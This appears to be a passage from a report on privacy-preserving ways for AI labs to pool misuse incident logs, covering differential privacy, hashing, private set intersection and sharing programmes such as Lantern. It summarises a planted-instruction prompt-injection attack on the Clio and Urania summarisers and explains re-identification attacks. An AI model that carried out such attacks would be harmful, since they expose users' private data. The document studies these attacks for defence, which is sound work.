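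Webb and colleagues object that a government agency would find it hard to justify weaker guarantees for some businesses than for others. They prefer to hide an organisation's exact figures within a range, without hiding that it is in the data. That suits employment records, because the existence of an employer such as Disneyland is already public. It suits incident logs less well, because a small company may want to hide that it had any flagged events at all. For a large API customer, which almost certainly has some, hiding the number could be enough.

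### Who adds the noise

So far a single collector has received the exact data from all three labs and added the noise. This arrangement gives the most accurate results, but the labs have to trust the collector, and Ted points out that keeping all the raw data in one place makes a break-in far more damaging. Alternatively, each lab could add noise to its own counts before sharing them.

In the third option, the local model, each person's device adds the noise before anyone else sees the data. The simplest version is a survey method called randomised response. Ted's example is a survey about illegal drugs in which each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let that flip decide their answer. A drug user says yes 75 per cent of the time and anyone else 25 per cent of the time, a ratio of three, so ε is about 1.1. No single answer proves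 whether that person uses drugs, but the surveyor can still estimate the overall rate.

Suppose the labs want to know how many of the 400,000 accounts have a flag in a given category, and that they spend the whole budget of ε = 1 on that question:

| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation, in accounts | Share of the 120,000 fraud accounts | Share of the 16 biological accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
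| A trusted collector | 1.4 | 0.001% | 9% |
| Each lab | 2.4 | 0.002% | 15% |
| Each account's own device | 607 | 0.5% | 3,800% |

If each lab adds its own noise, the counts are only slightly less accurate than if a trusted collector added it. They are equally accurate when the published table lists the labs separately, because each cell needs its own noise anyway and only one lab contributes to it. The labs could then publish without showing each other any exact figures. Cryptographic methods can compute a joint total without revealing any lab's share, which would reduce the noise to the trusted collector's level.

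Adding noise on each device doesn't suit incident logs, because the classifier runs on the lab's own servers and the lab already knows which accounts it flagged. It would also make counts of rare categories useless. If only flagged accounts sent a noisy answer, sending one would show that the account was in the log, so every user would have to answer. With 100 million users, the standard deviation of the count would be about 9,600 accounts.

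### Harms that the guarantee doesn't cover

Differential privacy doesn't hide true facts about groups. Dwork (2011) gives the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after she takes part in a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding would have raised her premiums even if she had not taken part.

Incident counts could do similar harm. If the tables showed that most of one country's flags were for fraud, a bank or another lab might refuse customers from that country, including people who had never used an AI model. The homogeneity attack on k-anonymity would still work in a region where nearly all flags are for fraud, because no reasonable amount of noise would hide that pattern.

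Small groups also get less protection than individuals. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one account becomes ε = 5 for a team of five whose accounts all appear in the log. An attacker who was 50 per cent sure that the team had been flagged could then become 99 per cent sure. A ring of 60 criminal accounts gets practically no protection, which is why the jailbreak in the earlier example can show up at all.

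The labs get no protection either. Lab A's fraud count would be accurate to within a few dozen events, so a newspaper could still rank the companies. If Lab A has also published an exact total elsewhere, or shared reviewers' notes on particular cases, the noise doesn't protect people in those releases. Somebody still has to keep the exact log to calculate the counts, so a thief who copied it would get every row without noise.

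## What happened when differential privacy was used on real logs?

Organisations have applied differential privacy to chatbot conversations, web page views, people's movements, health searches and the US census. Large counts stayed useful in nearly every case. Small groups usually vanished from the results or came with errors as big as the figures. These projects covered ordinary behaviour, not AI misuse, so their results apply to incident logs only by analogy.

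### Urania and chatbot conversations

The closest comparison is Google's Urania, which groups and describes conversations as Clio does but adds a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, tested it on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. It works in five steps:

1. Convert: a model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and a program turns the sentence into a list of numbers.
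2. Cluster: a differentially private algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins its nearest centre.
3. Drop small groups: the system adds noise to each group's size and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. Choose keywords: a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system counts the picks, adds noise and keeps the most frequent words.
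5. Summarise: a model writes a title and a description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the descriptions never receives a conversation. An attacker can still plant instructions in a chat, but that chat can contribute at most five words from the list.

Each private step uses part of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues measured how many topics survived by comparing Urania's output with that of a simplified Clio without formal guarantees. Adding up the parts of the budget in their main test gives these totals:

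| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The strictest setting, ε = 5, lost more than nine-tenths of the topics, and its formal privacy guarantee was still weak because an attacker's confidence in a guess about someone could rise from 1 to 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the clustering, which produced about 3,700 groups at the loosest setting and 300 at the strictest. Going from ε = 17 to 14 removed only 11 per cent of the summaries but 36 per cent of the topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Readers of an incident report made this way wouldn't know which kinds of abuse were missing.

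The surviving descriptions were often vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. The name of a new jailbreak wouldn't be on it either. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports that AI judges preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones up to 70 per cent of the time. But when a judge scored each kind separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, so the preference is weak evidence that either would help an investigator.

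Annamalai and colleagues ran their planted-conversation attack on Urania as well as on Clio. This was the 1,000-conversation test described earlier, in which guessing alone names the disease half the time:

| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 63% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen | 93% | 83% | 48% |

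The attack's success rate fell below the guessing rate at ε = 25 because the noise sometimes made Urania name an unrelated disease, which misled the attacker. This is a good result for Urania, but the formal guarantee at ε = 25 gives practically no protection, since it allows the odds of a belief to rise by a factor of 72 billion. The noise and the keyword list defeated one particular attack, and a better one might succeed. Knop and Liu claim that the guarantee makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, for example through planted instructions, but the Qwen result at ε = 50 shows that this depends on the privacy budget.

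Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation, not to each user. Someone with ten conversations in the data would have a guarantee of ε = 50 at the strictest setting in the topic test. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. In an incident log, repeat offenders and researchers whose work keeps setting off the same filter would have the weakest protection.

### Categories fixed in advance

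Urania uses much of its privacy budget to discover what people talk about. An incident log already has risk categories, so a system summarizing it could skip that step. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) tested this approach on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants. The system starts with a fixed list of themes, divides each text's weight among at most three of them, adds noise to the totals and publishes the ten largest. A model then writes a report from those ten figures, and a program rejects any claim that the figures don't support.

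Fixed themes also make reports comparable over time. Urania's groups can change with every run, so it's hard to tell from its output whether a kind of misuse has grown since last quarter.

Protecting a whole person did little harm to theme selection here. Razeghi limited each reviewer's total weight to that of one review, and the best methods still picked themes carrying nearly all the weight of the true top ten. The reports were bland, though. One restaurant summary gave "low" support to ten themes, including friendly staff, delicious food and pizza places. For the complaints, an AI judge scored a plain table of noisy counts for the official complaint categories slightly higher than the new system. The judge read only three summaries per method, so the difference is weak evidence, but labs could reasonably start with the plain table.

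Razeghi also planted a theme in the data to test when the system would report it, and the system rarely did when only a few texts contained it. A list of the ten largest themes would omit a rare one even without noise, so labs that copied this design would have to publish every category, however small.

Google already uses differential privacy to study real AI use. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company does this for Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. Some transcripts from users who have opted in go to hardware that Google's staff can't look inside. A small model there sorts them by topic, and the system releases only totals with noise added. Because the noise is added after the sorting, the privacy guarantee holds whatever developers ask the model, even if the question is designed to single out a user.

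Lagzdin and Ramage state the guarantee as ε = 1 per user. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that it covers one upload from one device. The two statements agree only if each user uploads once in the period. A lab that published "ε = 1" for incident data would also need to be careful about what the number covers.

The Recorder system also sets its own caps on what one upload can contribute, by estimating the 83rd percentile from a random part of the data. It uses the rest for the counts. Cheu and colleagues show why that estimate needs noise too. Suppose Alice's upload falls into either one group or two, and being in the second group would be embarrassing. An attacker adds 82 fake uploads that fall into one group and 17 that fall into two. Alice's value is then the 83rd percentile of the 100 uploads, so an exact cap would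 reveal whether hers is in the second group.

### Page views, movements and searches

Publishers had to make trade-offs to release behavioural counts over long periods with differential privacy. In June 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began publishing daily page views by country (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023, *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*). During the pandemic Google published changes in visits to shops, parks and other places (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020, *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports*) and trends in searches for about 400 symptoms (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020, *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset*).

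| Release | What the guarantee covers | ε | Most that one person can add | What the publisher withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, since February 2023 | One device for one day | About 1 | 10 different pages | Counts below 90 |
| Wikipedia, 2017 to 2023 | 30 page views in one day | 1 | No limit | Counts below 450 |
| Wikipedia, 2015 to 2017 | 300 page views in one day | 1 | No limit | Counts below 3,500 |
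| Google visits to public places | One user for one day | 1.76 | 4 pairs of place type and area, at each geographic level | Counts below 100 users, and changes that the noise could easily distort |
| Google symptom searches | One user for one day | 1.68 | 3 counts, at each geographic level | Figures with less than an even chance of being within 25% of the truth |

Wikimedia's current pageview data are the best argument for differential privacy here. The foundation previously rounded the figures and left out any page with 1,000 views or fewer from a country in a day. Differential privacy let it lower that threshold to 90, and the median number of figures it published per day rose from 9,000 to 360,000. A formal guarantee can therefore let an organisation publish more about small groups than a crude rule would. The noise has a standard deviation of about 18 views. More than 95 per cent of the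 published counts are within 50 per cent of the truth, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of counts above 150 are missing.

The older Wikipedia data fared much worse because Wikimedia had kept only hourly totals. Nobody could tell how many views came from one person, so Adeleye and colleagues had to hide a fixed number of views instead. Until February 2017 the software also counted a view each time an editor refreshed a preview, so the oldest data needed ten times as much noise. For that data, the foundation says only that fewer than 40 per cent of the 1,000 largest counts were missing. For 2017 to 2023, the median share missing was below 8 per cent. A lab that keeps only totals for old incidents would have the same difficulty. A lab that keeps account codes internally until it has applied the cap can add far less noise.

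Google's mobility reports withheld any percentage change that had at least a 5 per cent chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that, at county level, a place needed a few hundred recorded visitors a day for its figure to be published, so figures for thinly populated areas were the most likely to be withheld. The caps on each user's contribution removed little data, since 99 per cent of US users averaged three or fewer place-and-area pairs a day. Contributions to incident logs are much more uneven, so a cap would remove more of the data.

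For symptom searches, Google switched from daily to weekly figures where the numbers were small. It added the same amount of noise to a week's total as to a single day's, so the relative error fell about sevenfold. Labs could likewise publish counts of fraud incidents daily and extremism incidents monthly. But Google's guarantee covers a person's searches on one day, and someone who searches for the same symptom every day changes the weekly total by seven. The mobility reports have a similar limit. Their separate privacy budgets for public places, homes and workplaces add up to 2.64 a day, or about 18 a week.

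The noise also makes the data harder to analyze. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues gave 15 data analysts both versions of the Wikipedia figures. The analysts readily used the stated margin of error for a single count but struggled to work out the error in a ten-day average. The differentially private version was more accurate, and several analysts wrongly assumed that it therefore protected people less.

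Triedman and colleagues also recall that Facebook once gave researchers noisy statistics on social media use. The researchers couldn't verify that the data were complete, and the data later proved incomplete. Similarly, a lab that left embarrassing incidents out of a pooled log would be harder to catch if everyone else saw only noisy totals.

### The dispute over the US census

The 2020 census caused the fiercest argument over differential privacy, with lawsuits and years of complaints. The Census Bureau had protected earlier counts by swapping, which exchanges some households' records between areas. It adopted differential privacy after its own staff ran a test attack that exposed weaknesses in the 2010 data. According to PolicyMap's *How Will Differential Privacy Impact 2020 Census Data Quality?*, the Bureau added noise to nearly everything except the national and state population totals.

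Critics were most worried about small populations. Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020) quotes a researcher named Santos, who compared the old and new methods before the final counts came out. Santos found that the new method undercounted racial and ethnic minorities in rural areas and overcounted them in cities, with some gaps above 10 per cent, and feared that this would misdirect funding and hide health risks. The noise itself is unbiased, so the pattern probably comes from later adjustments, such as replacing negative counts with zeros, which inflated the example pool's weekly biological figures.

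Defenders of the Census Bureau's switch to differential privacy reply that the old figures were never exact, and that the change only made visible an error users had always ignored. Triedman and colleagues cite research that found that differential privacy reduced accuracy less than swapping did. PolicyMap expects the 2020 figures to be more accurate than comparable estimates from the Bureau's sample surveys.

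The defenders of differential privacy are more convincing about overall accuracy, since a gap between two altered sets of figures doesn't show which is wrong. But overall accuracy doesn't help a small town whose funding depends on one count. An incident table would have the same problem if a regulator used it to judge a small country or a minor product, and publishing margins of error wouldn't help if the regulator's formula left them out.

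### Would synthetic records help?

Labs could also publish a synthetic log. A program would measure patterns in the real log with differential privacy, then generate fictitious rows that follow those patterns. Researchers could sort and filter these rows as they like. Lagzdin and Ramage expect synthetic data to be a later use of Google's system.

But the invented rows can't contain more information about the real events than the noisy measurements behind them. Suppose the labs build a synthetic version of the example pool from ten noisy tables, one of which gives the number of events in each category. They split ε = 1 evenly across the tables and cap each account at ten events. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of 141, while the true number of biological events is 40. About a third of the time, the measured total would be zero or less and the synthetic log would contain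 no biological misuse. About 18 per cent of the time, it would contain more than 140 biological events. The rows would look equally realistic in both cases, so the error would be easier to miss than in a table with a stated margin of error.

Synthetic logs would suit people who write analysis software or want to practise on realistic data. They could also show broad patterns, such as the mix of common categories for each product. But an investigator who searched them for an unusual sequence of events might find one that never happened.

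### Which questions could a pooled log answer?

Wikimedia's settings give a sense of what a weekly release from the example pool would look like. Suppose each lab counts an account once per category per week, adds noise with a standard deviation of 18 and withholds counts below 90. The guarantee, at about ε = 1, would cover one account's activity in one week:

| Category | Accounts per lab per week | Typical error | Does the count appear? |
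|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3,077 | 0.6% | Always |
| Harassment | 821 | 2% | Always |
| Malware | 154 | 12% | Nearly always |
| Extremism | 21 | 87% | Almost never |
| Biological misuse | 0.4 | Over 4,000% | Almost never |

The labs could follow broad trends and compare the large categories. If malware accounts at one lab doubled in a week, the rise would be about six times the uncertainty in the comparison.

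If the number of extremism accounts doubled from 21 to 42, the table would almost certainly stay blank. The new jailbreak, with 60 accounts across the three labs, would have about a 5 per cent chance of appearing even if the labs had listed it in advance and published a joint total. Reserving part of the budget for new jailbreaks, as described earlier, lowers the threshold to about 27 accounts, low enough to find this one. But one biologist with dangerous intentions, or five people trying the same new method, would stay hidden at any reasonable ε, because the noise is designed to hide individuals and very small groups. To find them, labs have to compare unpublished records.

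## Can companies match the same account without exposing it?

Two labs can use private set intersection to find out which accounts they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. The matches can still expose someone, especially if a lab chooses its list to test a guess. The best-known programmes for sharing threat data instead show members the entries themselves and rely on rules about how members use them.

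In the example pool, a person with accounts at all three labs appears as three different people. To connect the accounts, the labs need a piece of information that all three hold, such as an email address, a phone number or an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

### Why hashing doesn't hide an address

A hash function turns any input into a string of characters that looks random. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the function backwards, so it seems safe for labs to swap hashed addresses and look for matches.

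An attacker can find the input without reversing the hash, by hashing every possible input and looking for a match. An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of IP address, has 32 bits, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion.

Hashed identifiers can be reversed when there are few possible values, as happened with New York City's taxi records. In 2014 the city released data on more than 173 million trips in response to a freedom-of-information request, according to Privacy International's *Improperly anonymised taxi logs pose reidentification risks*. Officials had hashed the drivers' licence numbers and the taxis' medallion numbers. Vijay Pandurangan, writing on an LSE blog, worked out that there were only about 3 million possible licence numbers and 19 million possible medallion numbers. Hashing all 22 million took less than two minutes, and the resulting table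 reversed every hash in the release.

At that speed, hashing every IPv4 address would take about six and a half hours. Computers are now much faster. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, say that reversing a hashed Social Security number takes seconds, and there are only about four times as many IPv4 addresses as possible Social Security numbers.

An attacker can identify many hashed email addresses by hashing the addresses in breach dumps and comparing the results. An attacker who suspects a particular person only has to hash that person's address. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling. A lab that received a competitor's hashed list could likewise recognise anyone whose address it already had.

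Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the taxi failure on the lack of salt, a long random string that the city should have attached to each number before hashing. A reader replied that salt would only have slowed the attack because there were so few possible plates. Salt is also a poor fit for matching, because two labs get the same hash for an address only if they use the same salt, and then either lab can hash possible addresses until it finds a match.

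### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider without the key can't test guesses. The protection depends on who has it:

- If all three labs hold the key, an employee with access to it at any of them can reverse the others' hashed IP addresses.
- If each lab has its own key, nobody else can reverse its hashes, but the same address gives a different hash at each lab and the labs can't match anything.
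- If an independent organisation holds the key, the labs have to send it their addresses. They can disguise an address mathematically so that the organisation applies the key without seeing it. The organisation must then limit requests, because a lab that could submit all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses would have its table again.

A stolen key exposes every log that used it. The labs could replace the key each quarter, but then they couldn't match an offender's account from one quarter to the next.

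A keyed hash that lets labs match accounts also gives each user the same pseudonym at every lab, which can help an attacker identify them. In the example pool, an attacker who knows one hour when a person tripped a filter at Lab A, and another at Lab B, has about 150 candidates at each lab. If the labs' logs use the same code for both accounts, usually only the target matches both hours.

### Private set intersection, step by step

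Private set intersection avoids a common code. Suppose Lab A has suspended Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, and Lab B has suspended Chloe, Dev, Emil and Fay. One widely used version works like this:

1. Both labs use the same public hash function to turn each email address into a number.
2. Each lab picks a secret number. Lab A picks 3 and Lab B picks 5.
3. Lab A raises each of its numbers to the power of 3, divides by 107 and keeps the remainder. It sends the four remainders to Lab B.
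4. Lab B raises those to the power of 5, again keeping the remainders, and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own four numbers, raised to the power of 5 in the same way.
5. Lab A raises Lab B's numbers to the power of 3 and compares the two lists.

| Lab | Account | Hash | After the lab's own secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | 12 | 16 | 83 |
| A | Ben | 35 | 75 | 19 |
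| A | Chloe | 58 | 51 | 6 |
| A | Dev | 71 | 103 | 46 |
| B | Chloe | 58 | 43 | 6 |
| B | Dev | 71 | 59 | 46 |
| B | Emil | 27 | 100 | 85 |
| B | Fay | 94 | 104 | 80 |

The order in which the labs apply their secrets makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same number. Lab A finds 6 and 46 on both lists and knows from the order of its own list that they are Chloe and Dev. It can't tell who 85 and 80 are. It could hash Emil's address, but it can't apply Lab B's secret to the result. Lab B learns only that Lab A's list has four entries, unless Lab A tells it more. Real systems use numbers far larger than 107 so that nobody can find a secret by trying all the possibilities.

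A variant reveals only the size of the overlap. In this example, Lab B would shuffle Lab A's four numbers before returning them. Lab A would still find two matches but would not know which accounts matched. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a paper on measuring online advertising, also describes a version that adds up a value attached to each shared account, such as its number of fraud flags.

All these versions look for exact matches, so a criminal who registers with a different email address at each lab won't appear in the overlap. Labs could compare phone numbers and payment cards as well, but *PrivacyGo* warns that Private-ID, a public tool for matching on several identifiers, reveals the size of the overlap for every combination of them. Three identifiers would produce seven counts. Matching on IP addresses may connect strangers, because a university or mobile operator can put many people behind one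 address.

### Adding up counts and using sealed hardware

Labs that need only a total can use secure aggregation, in which each lab hides its figure behind random numbers that cancel out. For example, 20 accounts at each of three labs are using the new jailbreak. Labs A and B agree on a random number, say 517, which A adds to its count and B subtracts. B and C do the same with 208, and A and C with 94. Lab A then reports 631, Lab B reports −289 and Lab C reports −282. No single report reveals a lab's count, but the three add up to 60. The total counts a person with accounts at two labs twice, because the method adds figures without comparing accounts. The method also needs at least three labs, because with two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With three, any two labs that work together can still learn the third's figure this way.

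Trusted hardware is more flexible. The labs encrypt their lists and send them to a processor that keeps its memory sealed off even from the people who run the machine. Before sending anything, each lab checks a signed statement from the chip showing which program is running. That program could do matching that is awkward with cryptography, such as detecting that two accounts with different email addresses use the same odd wording in their prompts. But the labs have to trust the chip's maker and the program, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

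### What the answer gives away

All these methods protect the lists during the computation, but none of them makes the result safe to reveal. Suppose Labs A and C use the size-only version to compare the accounts they have flagged for biological misuse in Iceland, and Lab C has just one, the Reykjavik biologist's. Lab C can then tell whether Lab A has flagged the biologist too, because the overlap will be one if it has and zero if it hasn't.

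A lab can also set up this situation on purpose by submitting a list with one real address and 999 invented ones. The size of the overlap then shows whether the real person is on the other lab's list. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) studies attackers who do this repeatedly with lists they choose. Testing people one at a time is slow, so the attackers test groups. If exactly one of 1,000 accounts is on the other list, the first query shows that there is one match, and at most ten more queries, each halving the group, identify the account.

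Halving isn't always the best strategy when queries are limited. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an attacker with eight names and two queries, whose first query shows that three of the eight are on the other list. Submitting four names next settles the status of 0.57 people on average, while submitting two settles 0.93. Small groups are more likely to be all on the list or all off it, and only those results are conclusive.

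Adding up values attached to the shared accounts can reveal even more. Suppose Lab A assigns 1 to Ana, 2 to Ben, 4 to Chloe and 8 to Dev, and learns the total for the shared accounts. The total can be 12 only if those accounts are Chloe's and Dev's, so one query reveals the whole overlap.

The usual defences each stop a simple version of the attack:

| Defence | What it stops | How an attacker could get round it |
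|---|---|---|
| Report an overlap only if it is at least 50 | Submitting one person with invented addresses | Add 49 accounts that the attacker has got onto both lists |
| Allow 15 queries a day | Testing a long list one name at a time | Test groups, which takes 11 queries for one account in 1,000 |
| Add noise to each answer | Relying on a single answer | Ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers |

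Noise protects people better when all queries share one privacy budget. With noise at ε = 1, an attacker who sees one answer can guess correctly whether a person is on the list about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Averaging 15 such answers raises that to about 90 per cent. If the labs instead make all 15 queries share a total budget of ε = 1, the attacker is right less than 73 per cent of the time, however the queries are designed.

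The noise has to be added before anyone sees the exact size of the overlap. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) does this with dummy records. Each company mixes some into its list, a random number of them match, and neither company can tell the dummy matches from the real ones. This protects against a company that follows the procedure but studies the results. It isn't compatible with existing protocols that protect against companies that cheat.

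Noise suits research better than enforcement. If Lab A has suspended 6,650 accounts and 500 of them are also on Lab B's list, an error of one or two in that count doesn't matter for research. But a lab that wants to suspend a particular account can't use noisy counts or noisy answers.

A threshold on the number of matches can limit action to the worst cases. *Federated Analytics* (2023), a survey, describes Apple's system for detecting child sexual abuse images, which compared a user's iCloud images with a database of known ones. Apple would pass on information about the user only if the matches exceeded the threshold. Labs could similarly reveal an account only after several of its identifiers matched, although a lab could cheat by submitting a target's details several times.

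### What companies already exchange

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends indicators of cyberattacks, such as malicious web addresses, directly to participants' security software. It carried more than 10 million indicators in 2024, up from about 1 million in 2023, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

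CRS's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains the programme's legal terms. Companies must remove personal information before they share. In return, the law protects them from lawsuits and antitrust liability over the sharing and exempts the shared information from disclosure rules. The Frontier Model Forum has asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, so AI labs would probably welcome similar terms. CRS reports that recent inspections found no personal information shared in breach of the act. But the latest inspection selected only 34 items from two years in which participants shared over 11 million, so it could easily have missed violations. Even a technical indicator can point to a person, since the IP address behind an attack may belong to a household whose router criminals have hijacked.

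The programme also shows how hard it is to hide who contributed. A company's name goes to other federal bodies only if the company agrees, but in 2024 one company supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection. Anyone who guessed that an unsigned indicator came from that company would have been right about nine times in ten. The number of participants fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

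The legal protection may not last. In *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that a stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law also doesn't specifically address AI, so it is unclear how far it would cover records of jailbreaks or of fraud committed with a chatbot.

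The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. At the end of 2024 it held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025). Hashing works much better here than it did for taxi licences, because nobody can list every possible image. Someone who already has a video can check whether it is in the database, but the hash is not linked to the user who posted it or the platform where it appeared. Members sign an agreement and follow a code of conduct, and each decides for itself what to do about a match. Anthropic joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

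Lantern, a programme for fighting child sexual exploitation, comes closest to matching accounts. It launched in August 2023 after a two-year pilot. In 2025 its members shared 983,602 signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*:

| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web links | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for AI models | 32,729 |
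| Account information | 6,941 |

Account information is less than 1 per cent of the total, but it can help companies find people whom none of them would have found alone. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man distributing abuse material. Block, a payments company, used them to find 18 Cash App accounts with suspected links to buying or selling such material. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities.

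Lantern's 31 member companies had to pass a review before joining. They may share only signals that are necessary and proportionate, and someone must check each case by hand before uploading it. A company that receives a signal must investigate on its own platform before acting, and Lantern doesn't trigger automatic bans. When the suspected offender is a child, companies send the information only to the company directly concerned. The Tech Coalition now wants to bring in more companies that offer AI products. All 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025 were web links from social media companies, mostly to apps that create fake nude images.

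### People listed by mistake

The greatest danger for an individual is that one company's mistake spreads to many others. The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, to assess Lantern before its launch. BSR considered risks including inaccurate or excessive action against users, and governments pressing the companies for user data. It reviewed the programme again when banks and payment companies joined. The second review treated access to financial services as a gateway to other rights, since a wrongly listed person could lose a bank account as well as a social media profile. BSR's recommendations included following the quality checks strictly and handling appeals carefully.

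The Tech Coalition replies that manual checks before upload and independent investigations afterwards protect users. These steps would stop a wrong entry from causing an automatic ban. But a reviewer who knows that another company has reported an account for child abuse may read ambiguous evidence more harshly. Two AI labs could also wrongly flag the same virologist, and the match would look like confirmation.

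Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. Companies delete signals when the retention period ends or when a signal breaks the sharing rules. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removal, so its records can't show how many of the 453 were mistakes. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a wrongly listed person would have to persuade that company to do so.

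GIFCT has drawn similar criticism over accuracy, although its entries describe content, not people. Researchers from the START terrorism research centre recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry them out during 2025. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, and GIFCT reports that nearly all of this feedback is agreement. But only about 2 per cent of the hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024.

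## Can access rules make up for imperfect anonymisation?

Rules about who may hold a log and what they may do with it can reduce the risk that remains after anonymisation, but European regulators accept them only in addition to altering the data. The most detailed example is the European Commission's order of 16 July 2026, which sets out how Google must share its search records with rival search engines. Searches differ from safety incidents, so the order applies to incident logs only by analogy. It protects people mainly by removing the links between their searches, and doing the same in an incident log would hide repeat offenders.

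### Google's first method

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology platforms, obliges Google to give competing search engines data on searches, clicks and rankings after anonymising the people who made the searches. *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, an account of the European Commission's reasoning in the trade publication PPC Land, describes the two minimum group sizes that protected users in the data set Google began offering in March 2024. Google released a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. It released a result's clicks and ranking only if at least five users had seen that result in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter.

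The two rules removed between 90 and 100 per cent of distinct searches (the Commission published this range instead of the exact figure). Over 13 months, 80 to 90 per cent of searches had only one user. Rivals can already answer common searches, so they wanted the rare ones, much as AI labs would want the rare incidents. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired just a small sample.

### What Google must do now

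Google must now release individual records in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches took place. Before release, it has to put the records through four steps:

1. Unlink: delete user names, IP addresses, device codes and the time of day, keep the date, and put the records in random order.
2. Suppress: delete a search if it contains a word, name or number that no more than 50 signed-in users have searched for in 13 months, or if it is longer than 95 per cent of searches in its language.
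3. Generalise: replace the location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, and check that at least 1,000 signed-in users that day share the region, language and device type. If they don't, give only the country. If the group is still too small, delete the record.
4. Relink: join up to three searches in a row if the user clicked on a suggested search or added words to the previous one.

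Desfontaines explains in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* (2026) that unlinking is the most important step, because it turns each user's history into a "haystack" of single searches. Desfontaines, the privacy consultant who criticised Clio, was a paid adviser to the Commission and helped to design the method. AOL skipped this step and kept a number for each user, which let reporters trace Thelma Arnold.

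The rare-word rule is meant to remove secrets such as passport numbers, parcel tracking codes and private web links, and the length limit is meant to remove documents that people paste into the search box by accident. For English, the limit is between 50 and 75 characters. Both rules are much less strict than Google's old one because they test the parts of a search rather than the whole search. "Bus from dundrum to red cow" may be a rare search, but its words are common. The new word rule removes only 10 to 20 per cent of distinct searches.

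Google objected that a combination of common words can identify someone. That is right in principle, as the reviewer's note about salmon viruses, a university and a grant report due in April showed. The Commission replied that the rule treats full names, addresses and phone numbers as single items and that the other steps add protection.

The 1,000-user floor is k-anonymity with a large k, applied to only three columns, and it has the same weakness to attackers who create fake accounts. Most groups should be far larger than 1,000. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, its public explanation of the order, puts 95 per cent of users in groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives a lower but compatible minimum of 25,000.

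### Who may receive the data, and on what terms

A recipient must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. Chatbots that search the web qualify. Google may refuse companies under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data-protection risk. These conditions make it hard for someone to set up a fake search engine just to get the data.

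Every recipient must also sign a contract with these terms:

- It keeps the data in a separate computing environment, where staff can't search it together with other data or copy it to their own machines.
- It doesn't link the records to other records or try to identify anyone. Even a failed attempt breaks the contract.
- It uses the data only to improve its search service, and not to train general-purpose AI models.
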